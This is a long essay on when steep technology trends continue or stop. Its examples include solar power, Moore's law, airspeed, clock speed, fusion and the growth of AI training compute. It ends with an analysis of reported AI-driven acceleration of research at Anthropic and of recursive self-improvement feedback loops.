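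The IEA expects 632 GW in 2030 and BloombergNEF expects 658 GW, both close to the 2025 level. The IEA is once more forecasting a plateau after steep growth. Its record is a reason to doubt that forecast, but BloombergNEF, which recently erred in the opposite direction, now expects nearly the same.

If yearly solar installations levelled off, Moore's rule and Wright's rule would finally give different forecasts. The world's total solar capacity passed 3,000 GW in early 2026, and at around 600 GW a year it would take five years to double, up from about three. If costs fall by 27% per doubling, as in the example above, then under Wright's rule the yearly fall would slow from 10% to about 6%, while under Moore's it would stay at 10%.

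Farmer and Lafond noticed that production was more likely than cost to stray from an exponential. Their rough extrapolation projected that solar power would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. In 2025, solar supplied a little over 8% of the world's electricity, and electricity is only part of the energy the world uses. They compared their projection with an IEA scenario in which solar panels supplied 16% of electricity in 2050. That scenario now looks too low, since solar generation grew by roughly a quarter in 2025.

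Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes a similar pattern in the United Nations' projections of birth rates. In several countries where birth rates were falling steadily, each new projection showed the decline leveling off soon, but it continued. The decline may recently have stopped in South Korea, while rates in Colombia and Chile are still falling. The essay presents the solar power and birth rate forecasts as notorious mistakes, so they show how forecasters can err but not how often. It would be just as easy to list cases where forecasters extrapolated a trend and were wrong.

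### Which technologies are in the data

The hindcasts are less open to that objection, because Nagy and colleagues used every record they could find that met their conditions. But those conditions included at least ten years of unbroken data on both cost and production, so a technology that improved rapidly for four years and then disappeared would probably have been left out.

Farmer and Lafond narrowed the selection further by removing 13 of their original 66 technologies that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen. They based that decision on each technology's whole record, including years that their hindcasts then treated as the future, so a forecaster at the time couldn't have known which technologies to leave out. They repeated the analysis with random halves of the data and got similar results, but every half came from the same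 selected group.

The excluded technologies may be more typical. Way and colleagues write that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after adjusting for inflation. The cost of capturing and storing carbon dioxide, for example, has not declined at all in fifty years of commercial use. The good results for trend lines therefore apply to technologies already known to be improving, and give little help in identifying those technologies early.

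Steep trends are also rare in the data. Of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals, and 48 became cheaper by no more than about 11% a year. Only transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing became cheaper faster than that, by 30% to 57% a year. Four of those five are electronic hardware, so the evidence about very fast trends comes largely from one industry.

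Forecasts for young technologies also depend on assumptions that a long record would help to settle. *The structure of technological learning* examines electrolysers, where forecasters must decide whether experience in one country, or with one design, lowers costs for the others. Different reasonable assumptions lead to substantially different forecasts, even when costs fall by the same percentage with each doubling of experience.

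These results are even harder to apply to what a technology can do. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright studied how a fixed design became cheaper to manufacture and ignored improvements from new designs. Cost, unlike capability, also has a natural unit, though it is an imperfect measure. For example, Farmer and Lafond's data track only the price of television sets, which also improved enormously in quality.

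AI systems change in a similar way, since a new model often does things that the previous one could not do at any price. The AI trend most comparable to those in the hindcasts would be the cost of completing a fixed task to a fixed standard. To extrapolate capability itself, researchers first have to choose a scale for measuring it. Farmer and Lafond's formula works for any quantity whose logarithm behaves like a random walk with drift, but a handful of yearly scores is not enough to establish that a capability measure behaves this way.

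## Which steep trends lasted, and what stopped the others?

Hindcasts measure how far trend lines usually miss, but they are of little use for explaining why a particular trend ends, and the histories of single technologies are more useful for that. The number of components on a chip, the speed of aircraft, the clock speed of processors and the performance of fusion experiments all grew roughly exponentially for years, but only the component count kept growing without a long halt.

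### Moore's two forecasts

Moore was research director at Fairchild Semiconductor when he published *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* in 1965. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of silicon and packaging, but it also raises the chance that a defect will ruin the chip. At any time, therefore, some number of components gives the lowest cost per component. In 1965 that number was about 50, and it had roughly doubled every year. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew his trend line through five data points, from 1959 to 1964. He extended the line to 1975, where it reached 65,000 components.

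The number doubled nine times in the next ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips*, so Moore's forecast of more than thousandfold growth was too high by only about a factor of two.

Five points are very few for a ten-year forecast, but Moore also had engineering evidence. He calculated that manufacturers could already make parts small enough to fit 65,000 into a quarter of a square inch. He saw no fundamental obstacle to making nearly every chip free of defects, and he argued that such a chip wouldn't overheat. Meeting the forecast would take a lot of engineering, but it didn't depend on anyone discovering a new method.

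In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore split the growth since 1959 into three sources.

| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Increase | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20-fold | 3.7 years |
| Finer lines | 32-fold | 3.2 years |
| Cleverer circuits and layouts | about 100-fold | 2.4 years |
| All three together | about 65,000-fold | 1 year |

Clever design had contributed most, as engineers filled space that earlier chips had left for wiring and insulation. But the newest memory chips had almost no such space left, and Moore thought clever design could add at most another factor of four. He expected the other two sources of growth to continue. The effects of the three multiply, so losing one would slow the trend without ending it, and he forecast that growth would slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade.

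That forecast has been fairly accurate. Each of the two pieces of silicon in Nvidia's 2024 Blackwell processor has 104 billion transistors, which implies that transistor counts have doubled about every 2.4 years since 1975.

Moore's revised prediction, that transistor counts would double every two years, held up for more than 50 years, though The Indian Express credits his original prediction of yearly doubling. Over fifty years, yearly doubling would produce 34 million times as many transistors as doubling every two years. In a 1996 mailing-list post, *PREDICTION*, Gregory Sullivan had already noticed that people quoted the law with a doubling time of 18 months instead of the original 12.

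### Airspeed and the Air Force's curve

The Wright brothers' aeroplane reached 61 km/h in October 1905. On 28 July 1976 an SR-71 Blackbird, an American spy plane, flew at 3,530 km/h. The speed record had grown by about 6% a year, doubling every 12 years, and it has not been broken since.

Astral Codex Ten describes this rise as three or four generations of engine. Propellers gave way to turbojets, and turbojets to ramjets, which use the aircraft's speed to compress the incoming air. The SR-71's engines worked partly as ramjets at top speed. Each generation improved until it neared its limits and a better engine replaced it. The essay attributes the final halt to a lack of economic and regulatory will to develop a successor.

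Physics made each further gain in speed expensive. The Czech article *Nejslavnější americký špionážní letoun by bez pomoci Moskvy nikdy nevzlétl* (Centrum.cz) reports that the SR-71's leading edges heated to more than 260 °C, while ordinary aluminium alloys soften above 150 °C. The designers had to make 93% of the airframe from titanium, which is costly and very hard to machine. But heat didn't fix the record at 3,530 km/h, since *Could NASA's SR-71 Blackbird Be Modified To Reach Mach 4?* (Altman, Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) reports that the airframe could go faster with new engines. Regulation can't have mattered much to a military spy plane either. The trend most likely stopped for lack of demand, because the few governments that could afford a faster crewed aircraft had satellites and missiles to do its work.

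In 1953, staff at the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research drew a speed curve, running from walking through horses, ships, trains and aeroplanes to missiles, to convince people that space flight was close. G. Harry Stine, a former rocket engineer, described it in a 1961 essay, *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*. By Stine's account, officers used the curve to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital speed late in 1957, and escape velocity, the speed needed to leave Earth for good, soon afterwards. Sputnik went into orbit in October 1957.

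Stine extended the same curve and concluded that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982". The curve bent upwards even on a logarithmic scale, so its doubling time was shrinking, and such a curve, unlike an exponential, can reach infinity in a finite time. If one doubling takes 16 years and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + … = 32 years. Other curves in the essay implied that people born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents, and that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the Sun produces.

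The 1957 forecast covered four years and relied on rockets, which already existed, whereas the 1982 forecast covered 21 years and required a new kind of space drive. Stine admitted he had no idea how the drive would work. Even the successful forecast warrants some caution, because Stine reported it after the event and didn't mention how many other curves the Air Force had drawn.

The airspeed record stood at about 3,330 km/h in 1967 and has risen by only 6% since. In *Conservatives*, published that year, F. H. Clauser criticised engineers for imagining natural barriers that would flatten the curves for aircraft speed and other measures. At the time, past forecasts seemed to show that people who expected a slowdown were always wrong.

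The technology blog The Technium describes a chart by George Whitesides, then chief executive of Virgin Galactic, that shows the top speed of human vehicles climbing for two centuries and then leveling off. Whitesides still extended the curve, noting that vehicles would reach the speed of light by 2060 if tenfold increases resumed.

### Processor clock speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles its circuits complete per second. Intel's first microprocessor ran at 740 kilohertz in 1971, and its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz in late 2004, a doubling about every 2.7 years. By 2024, the fastest desktop processors reached about 6 gigahertz, in short bursts, whereas the earlier rate of growth would have taken them past 600 gigahertz.

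Heat stopped the trend. The power a circuit uses is roughly proportional to CV²f, where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. Suppose engineers make every part 1.4 times smaller, which divides C by 1.4. If they also divide V by 1.4 and multiply f by 1.4, each transistor uses half as much power and takes up half the area, so the chip gets no hotter. Moore pointed out in 1965 that smaller circuits could run faster at the same power per unit area.

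By about 2005, engineers could hardly lower the voltage any further, because transistors designed for very low voltages leak too much current when they are off. At a fixed voltage, shrinking each transistor and raising the clock speed as before leaves its power unchanged but halves its area, so the heat per unit area doubles. Manufacturers therefore nearly stopped raising clock speeds and used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip.

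Transistor counts and clock speeds had risen together for more than thirty years, so a computer buyer in 2000 could easily have taken them for one trend. A forecaster who knew about the voltage requirement would have had a reason to treat them separately.

### The fusion triple product

Fusion experiments release energy by joining light atomic nuclei in a very hot gas called a plasma. Researchers often measure progress by the triple product, the plasma's density multiplied by its temperature and by the time it holds its heat. For decades the leading machines were tokamaks, which use magnets to confine the plasma in a ring.

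*Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) reports that the best tokamak triple product rose from 2.0 × 10¹⁶ in 1969 to 7.9 × 10²⁰ in 1995, in the paper's units. This 40,000-fold increase amounts to a doubling every 1.7 years, faster than Moore's revised law. No tokamak in the paper's data has done better since, and most of the rise was over by 1991, when the European machine JET reached 6.1 × 10²⁰. ITER's *Fusion Energy* lists the Japanese JT-60 as the record holder, possibly because laboratories have calculated the confinement time differently, but JT-60's best results also date from the 1990s.

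The American tokamak that set the 1995 record, TFTR, closed after a final series of experiments from 1993 to 1997, according to PPPL's *50 Years of Fusion Research*. Physicists expected a much larger machine to do better, and 35 countries agreed to build one, ITER, in France. The project began in 2006 with a budget of $6 billion and a completion date of 2016. By 2024 the estimated cost was about $22 billion (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), and Wurzel and Hsu now project ITER's result for 2039. If ITER reaches the planned 7.4 × 10²¹ that year, the tokamak record will have doubled about every 14 years since 1995.

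Cost and delay explain most of this halt, but researchers' aims also changed. In 2021 and 2023, JET's teams tested longer pulses and ways of operating ITER instead of trying to beat the triple-product record. They set records for the total energy from one experiment, with 59 megajoules in 2021 and 69 in 2023.

After 2000, fusion progress stalled in tokamaks but continued with lasers. The National Ignition Facility in California compresses fuel with laser beams. In December 2022, one of its experiments released 1.5 times as much energy as the lasers delivered, and in April 2025 another released 4.13 times as much. The triple product doesn't capture this progress because it falls in the facility's best experiments, where the fuel burns well and so blows itself apart sooner. Wurzel and Hsu therefore stop plotting it for the facility after 2021.

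### One long trend from many short ones

| Trend | Steep growth | Doubling time | Afterwards | Main cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components per chip | 1959–1975 | 1 year | Doubling every 2 to 2.5 years | Little space left to fill |
| Airspeed record | 1905–1976 | 12 years | No new record | Cost and lack of demand |
| Clock speed | 1971–2004 | 2.7 years | About 60% higher after 20 years | Heat |
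| Tokamak triple product | 1969–1995 | 1.7 years | No new record by 2025 | Cost of the next machine |

A forecaster couldn't have picked out the trend that lasted from these growth rates, but the economics might have helped. Each advance in chips made components cheaper, and Moore expected their cost to fall by 90% between 1965 and 1970. Cheaper chips attracted more buyers, whose spending funded the next advance. Faster aircraft and bigger tokamaks cost more each time and earned little in return. Clock speed doesn't fit this explanation, though, since plenty of people would have paid for a 10-gigahertz processor.

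Long exponential trends often consist of several S-curves, each from a different method. Suppose every method improves performance tenfold over ten years and then stops. If a successor is always ready by then, performance keeps growing by 26% a year. If each successor arrives five years late, the average drops to 17%. If no successor arrives, growth ends, even if the trend was smooth until then.

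Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, see this pattern even in Moore's Law. They fitted six successive S-curves to the number of transistors per unit area on Intel's processors from 1959 to 2013. In each wave, density rose at least tenfold within about six years and then hardly changed for at least three years. Six S-curves have so many adjustable numbers that a good fit isn't strong evidence that the waves are real. But if they are, a forecaster who looked only at the latest three years could have wrongly concluded several times that the trend had ended.

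A new method often starts out worse than the one it will replace. By Stine's figures, the aeroplane of 1903 flew at 30 miles an hour, while a train reached 128 in 1905. Aeroplanes were faster than trains by the 1920s, but a chart of speed records would not have shown them until they took the lead. To judge whether a trend can continue after its current method reaches its limits, a forecaster has to look at slower or weaker alternatives and ask whether anyone will pay to develop them.

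### Before the first sale and after the first 1%

Some technologies improve steeply before they have any customers. In *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, Funk and Magee (2015) studied 13 technologies whose cost and performance improved significantly before commercial production. They attribute the gains to deliberate research, which created new materials, changed manufacturing processes and made features smaller. Experience in commercial production, which Wright's rule uses to explain progress, can't account for these gains because there was none. A forecaster can therefore sometimes measure a trend years before a product goes on sale. But Funk and Magee chose technologies that had improved, so their study can't show how many others stayed in the laboratory without improving.

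Growth in use can also stop being exponential fairly early. In a 2009 Nature article, Gert Jan Kramer and Martin Haigh of the oil company Shell described a common path for new energy sources. A source grows exponentially for a few decades, roughly tenfold per decade, until it supplies around 1% of the world's energy. After that it grows linearly, adding a similar amount each year. One reason to expect a slowdown is that power stations last for decades. If they last 40 years, an industry that has met all the demand needs to replace only 2.5% of them a year, so it can't keep expanding its factories at the old rate.

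The climate researcher Glen Peters disputed this pattern, arguing that the older energy sources, apart from nuclear power, are still growing exponentially, but more slowly because they compete with one another (recounted in Shell, 2020). Slow exponential growth is hard to distinguish from linear growth over short periods. After a decade, a source that grows by 2% a year is 22% larger, while one that adds 2% of its original size each year is 20% larger.

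Solar power is a current test of Kramer and Haigh's pattern. It supplies 8% of the world's electricity, which is probably a little under 2% of all the energy people use. If yearly installations now level off, as the IEA and BloombergNEF expect, total capacity will grow linearly. Solar power would then have followed the pattern, though with the shift to linear growth coming at a somewhat higher share than Kramer and Haigh described.

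### Is there a base rate?

A forecaster studying a steep young trend would like to know what fraction of such trends continued for another five or ten years. Calculating that base rate would require a list of all the trends that looked steep at some past date, whether or not they continued, and nobody seems to have made one.

The widest survey of improvement rates estimates how fast technologies improve, not how long they continue at that pace. It covers more than 1,700 technologies and puts their average improvement at 19% a year, according to the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Supply Side Liberal's *What the Typical Rate of Improvement in Various Technologies Means* (2021). That equals a doubling about every four years, so most of the trends in the table above were unusually steep. But the researchers predicted nearly all these rates from patents. MIT News reports that earlier work had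 measured only 30 technologies directly, and that those account for less than 15% of US patents.

Famous examples are a poor substitute, because a trend usually has to last a while before anyone writes about it. Every trend in the table, including those that stopped, grew steeply for at least 16 years.

Suppose that of 100 steep trends, 80 end within five years, 15 end between five and twenty years, and 5 last longer. If people remember only the trends that lasted more than five years, they will think that 25% of steep trends last more than twenty years, when the true figure is 5%. Adding notorious failures such as Stine's doesn't correct the error, because they are notorious for their absurd forecasts, not for being typical.

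Even with a complete list of steep trends, we would need a rule for what counts as lasting. Moore's Law lasted half a century if we allow its doubling time to lengthen from one year to two, but failed within about ten years if we don't.

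## Can the inputs behind AI progress show how long it can continue?

Even without a base rate, a forecaster can break a trend into its causes. In 1975, Moore split the growth in components per chip into three sources, saw that one was nearly used up, and forecast a longer doubling time. A forecaster can do the same for AI by identifying the inputs that drive progress, projecting each one, and asking which will run out first.

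If an input doubles every T months and can grow by a factor of R before it reaches a limit, the trend can last at most T × log₂(R) months. A rough estimate of the limit can be enough, as in Hubbert's forecast of US oil production. For an input that doubles every 3.4 months, a limit ten times higher extends the trend by only about eleven months.

### The cost of doubling every 3.4 months

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the source of Amodei and Hernandez's 3.4-month doubling time, named three drivers of AI progress: better algorithms, more data and more training compute. It measured only compute, the easiest of the three to count. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, while doubling every two years, as in Moore's Law, would have produced a sevenfold increase.

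OpenAI attributed most of the growth to researchers' willingness to buy and use more chips at once, though better chips also contributed. AlexNet had used two GPUs, but by 2016 the largest projects used 10 to 100. OpenAI thought the trend could continue for several more years, because the largest runs still used hardware worth less than $10 million, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware.

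Critics soon calculated what this growth in compute would cost. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018), a guest post for the research group AI Impacts, started from AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that had probably cost about $10 million. The compute used in the largest experiments was growing roughly tenfold a year, while the price of a computation was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of those experiments was growing almost as fast as their compute.

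Carey assumed that the United States government would spend at most 1% of GDP, or $200 billion, on one experiment, about the share of GDP it had spent on the Manhattan Project. Carey calculated that the trend would reach that level in five to six years, though the same figures, combined correctly, give 4.5 to 5.5 years. A company that could spend $20 billion would reach its limit a year or so earlier. Even if new hardware made computation a further thousand times cheaper, the trend could last only about ten years.

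Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, also a guest post for AI Impacts, saw the trend as a reason to doubt that progress would be rapid. If compute had grown faster than people realised, each increase had produced less progress than they thought. Progress would also slow once the growth in compute became unaffordable. Drug discovery researchers similarly worry when spending soars but the number of new drugs doesn't.

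Neil Thompson and colleagues similarly found in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) that the compute needed for better results was growing faster than hardware was improving. In a 2021 article for IEEE Spectrum, they estimated that the compute needed for image recognition rose with at least the ninth power of performance. Halving the error rate would then take about 500 times as much compute (2⁹ = 512).

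*AI and Compute*, by Georgetown University analysts Lohn and Musser (2022), gave the most detailed cost forecast. It extended the 3.4-month trend using the cloud computing prices of the time.

| Date | Cost of the largest training run if the trend continued | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | $450 million | – |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | National Ignition Facility |
| May 2023 | $13 billion | Search for the Higgs boson |
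| October 2024 | $450 billion | A year of the Apollo programme, as a share of GDP |
| June 2026 | More than $20 trillion | US GDP |

Even if the compute available per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would pass US GDP in May 2027, only 11 months later than the June 2026 date without falling prices. Chip supply was just as tight a limit, since by the end of 2025 a single model on the trend line would have needed every AI chip in every data centre for three years.

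### The trend slowed and growth continued

Lohn and Musser suspected that the 3.4-month trend had already ended when they wrote, and they were right. OpenAI's GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend implied for its release date in 2020. GPT-4, which Epoch AI puts at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, used around 1% of what the trend implied for March 2023. But compute kept growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimates growth of four to five times a year, compared with more than elevenfold on the old trend.

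Carey was right that company budgets couldn't sustain the old rate of compute growth, and growth slowed well before anyone had to spend $20 billion on one experiment. Thompson and colleagues were right that chips weren't improving fast enough to supply the extra compute, so companies had to buy far more of them. Lohn and Musser correctly predicted that growth in compute would "slow rather than end abruptly".

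The critics were less accurate about what would follow. Garfinkel was right that the growth was unsustainable, but also expected disappointing progress once growth slowed. Lohn and Musser expected researchers to rely less on enormous training runs and more on better algorithms and specialised applications. Algorithms improved, but companies also kept building larger models. At 4.5-fold growth a year, compute still increases more than 1,800-fold in five years.

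Carey calculated how long compute could keep growing at one rate, as did Lohn and Musser. If growth slows early, compute takes longer to reach the limit. A 20,000-fold increase takes about four years at the old rate, but six and a half years if compute grows 4.5-fold a year.

### Why the first years are the steepest

Compute could grow so steeply at first only because the early experiments were very cheap. It grew 300,000-fold in about five years. Given Carey's figures for falling prices, spending on the largest experiment must have grown 17,000- to 115,000-fold over that time. If that spending ended at $10 million, it started at about $90 to $600. A researcher can raise spending from $600 to $6,000 without asking many people, but hardly any organisation can raise it from $6 billion to $60 billion.

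Suppose a laboratory spends $1,000 on its largest experiment and raises that tenfold a year until, after seven years, it is spending its full budget of $10 billion. From then on, spending grows only as fast as the budget, at 30% a year. If a dollar buys 50% more computing power each year, the compute used grows 15-fold a year for the first seven years and about twofold a year afterwards. The first seven years of data form a straight line on a logarithmic chart and don't show the sustainable rate.

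A new training method can produce the same pattern inside a large budget. In reinforcement learning, developers let a model attempt tasks and adjust its weights to make successful behaviour more likely. If this takes 1% of the training budget and grows tenfold a year, it will use the whole budget after two years. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, considers whether such growth explains the fast progress of 2024 and 2025, and guesses that it could continue for little more than another year. The post estimates that two years at double the usual pace would still have a lasting effect, leaving models able to complete tasks about ten times longer than they otherwise could.

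Longer training runs are another temporary source of growth. Total compute is the computing power of the chips multiplied by the time they run, so developers can increase it by training for longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* assumes that runs will stop lengthening when they reach a year. They could stop sooner, because a company that trains one model for a year risks releasing it after competitors have moved on to better chips and algorithms. In Epoch's most aggressive scenario, no run should last more than six months. Once runs stop lengthening, compute can grow only as fast as companies add computing power.

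### Power, chips, data and latency

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimated the largest training run that four physical limits would allow by the end of the decade. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, the largest run would use about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by then, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 used. Epoch concluded that a run of that size would probably be feasible.

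| Limit | Expected by 2030 | Largest possible training run (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, many US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | Equivalent of 20–400 million Nvidia H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

A token is a word, part of a word, or a similarly small piece of an image or recording. Latency is the time data takes to pass through the network's layers and between chips. Each training step has to wait for the previous one, and steps take longer in larger models, so beyond some size a training run would take too long no matter how many chips it used.

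Power looked like the tightest limit, followed closely by chips. The estimates for each limit vary widely, but because growth is fast, the dates they imply are closer together. The highest power estimate for a single site is 30 times the lowest, a difference of about two and a half years at fourfold annual growth. For data, the range is more than 3,000-fold, or nearly six years.

The data limit also depends on how developers design their models. Many recent models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their weights for each token. *Slowdown After 2028*, another forum post, cites research in which sparse models needed three to six times as many tokens per active weight as ordinary ones to make the best use of their compute. Training compute is roughly six times the number of active weights multiplied by the number of tokens. With a fixed supply of tokens, a model that needs six times as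 many per active weight can have only a sixth of the active weights, so the largest worthwhile run uses a sixth of the compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, the limit would arrive about 15 months earlier. Sparse models partly make up for this by getting more out of each operation.

Investors can also slow the growth before any physical limit does. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors prefer to expand in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, and to see the returns before paying for the next stage. Growth therefore slows when each larger stage takes longer to build. In early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure.

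Growth in AI chip sales has already slowed. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the compute used in the largest training runs keeps growing fivefold a year while the world's supply grows 2.5-fold, their share of that supply will double each year. If the largest run started at 5% of the supply, its successors would need all of it in a little over four years. Companies also need chips to serve their customers, so the growth of training runs would have to slow well before then.

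### Algorithms and research labour

Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less compute. Lohn and Musser cite a finding that matching AlexNet took a 25th as much compute in 2018 as in 2012, which means algorithmic efficiency improved about 1.7-fold a year. To make up for compute growth falling from 11.5-fold to 4.5-fold a year, efficiency would have had to improve about 4.4-fold a year. They therefore doubted that algorithms could fill the gap, though they noted that efficiency in some fields had improved much faster over short periods.

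Forecasters can't learn much from physical limits such as power about how far algorithms can improve, but they can estimate how much research each improvement takes. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and spring 2026, they made training about 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that each 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of labour, or $2,500 at $150 an hour, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. If every 1% gain had taken the same effort, the whole 33-fold improvement would have taken about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person.

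METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve one of the later records. Careful checks showed that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no improvement. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, whereas $10,000 of human work would be expected to gain about 4%. These models were therefore still a weak substitute for human researchers on this task, although the two newer ones had begun to contribute. Laboratories have since built much stronger models.

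### Acceleration at Anthropic

If AI can do research, the number of human researchers no longer limits research labour, and progress in AI increases one of its own inputs. From August to October 2026, METR spent eleven weeks studying whether this was happening at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR's staff wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

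The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Three of the models used in that estimate were unreleased. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could argue that there was a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and no lasting change in the rate.

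METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, METR's best guess is that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its research. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model reported an even larger effect, saying it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR found such reports hard to interpret. If they were accurate, a twelvefold gain in productivity had only doubled the pace of progress. Either staff overestimated the gain, or research also depends on things that AI doesn't increase, such as the computing power available for experiments.

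Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgement more than is ideal. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

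Rodriguez describes a different reading of the published scores by the philosopher Toby Ord. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that, Ord finds that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR's conclusion rests mainly on the redacted evidence. That may be true, but it doesn't help outsiders judge the conclusion.

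METR lists reasons why Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models, possibly because the company was catching up.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano argue that spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* says some other sceptics make a similar point, and notes that Anthropic's spending on compute seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR's finding about training compute doesn't fully answer this argument, because a company also spends money on experiments, data, staff and running its research agents.

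The two explanations also overlap. If Anthropic runs ten times as many copies of Claude on research problems, the extra progress comes partly from AI and partly from the money spent on chips. A forecaster needs to know how much of the gain comes from each. Gains from extra spending will fade when spending growth slows, as the 3.4-month trend did, but gains from better models could continue because each model helps build the next.

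AI progress has also accelerated before without much help from AI. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Matheus Popst notes that scores on Epoch AI's index began to rise faster in 2024, which Popst estimates was at least 18 months before AI coding tools were speeding up researchers. Popst suggests this happened because laboratories were scaling up expensive new methods from a very low starting point.

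### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Suppose that a 1% improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further improvement of g%, which in turn produces one of g²%, and so on. If g is below 1, the improvements shrink and add up to 1/(1 − g) percent, so a g of 0.5 doubles the original improvement. If g is 1 or more, the improvements never die out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Wu, 2026) models several such loops and finds that acceleration depends on the product of the strengths of the links in each loop. A rough calculation with existing data suggests that the loops are too weak to sustain themselves but are getting stronger.

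Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In the simple model above, that puts g between 0.1 and 0.2, so a 1% improvement would grow to at most 1.25%. This can be compatible with METR's result, because AI tools might double the pace of research only once, whereas a self-sustaining loop would keep raising it.

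METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data, training compute and compute for experiments, and saw none likely to stop progress within 12 months. It was not confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks. METR had better data on inputs than any outside forecaster is likely to get, and it looked only a year ahead.

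### How inputs turn into capability

The number of components on a chip equals the chip's area multiplied by the number of components per unit of area, so in 1975 Moore could project each factor and multiply them. No comparable formula links compute, data and research to what an AI system can do.

Carey tried to make the link by comparing the compute used in AI experiments with the amount needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years, long enough to grow up. Published estimates of the brain's computing needs gave a median of 7 million petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is about 10²⁰ operations. But the estimates ranged from 200, which AlphaGo Zero had already exceeded, to 70 trillion, far more than anyone could afford before the trend ended. Even a forecaster who knew exactly how much compute would be available could learn little from that range about when AI would match a person.

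Past data can show roughly how much capability improves as compute grows, but that relationship can change. If every tenfold increase in compute added the same number of points to a capability index, progress should have slowed by nearly 40% when compute growth fell from 11.5-fold to 4.5-fold a year. But Epoch AI found that the rate of progress on its index nearly doubled in 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Developers had found another way to use compute to improve capability, by training models to reason and letting them take longer on each answer.

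A forecaster who had studied only chips, power and data would have had no reason to expect that method to arrive in 2024 rather than 2020 or 2030. Carey's limits on the old trend held up, as did Lohn and Musser's, but such limits apply only to the methods in use when they are calculated. A new method may need less of the scarce input, or start out so cheap that developers can scale it up a thousandfold before cost becomes a constraint.

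## What does a trend's age say about its remaining life?

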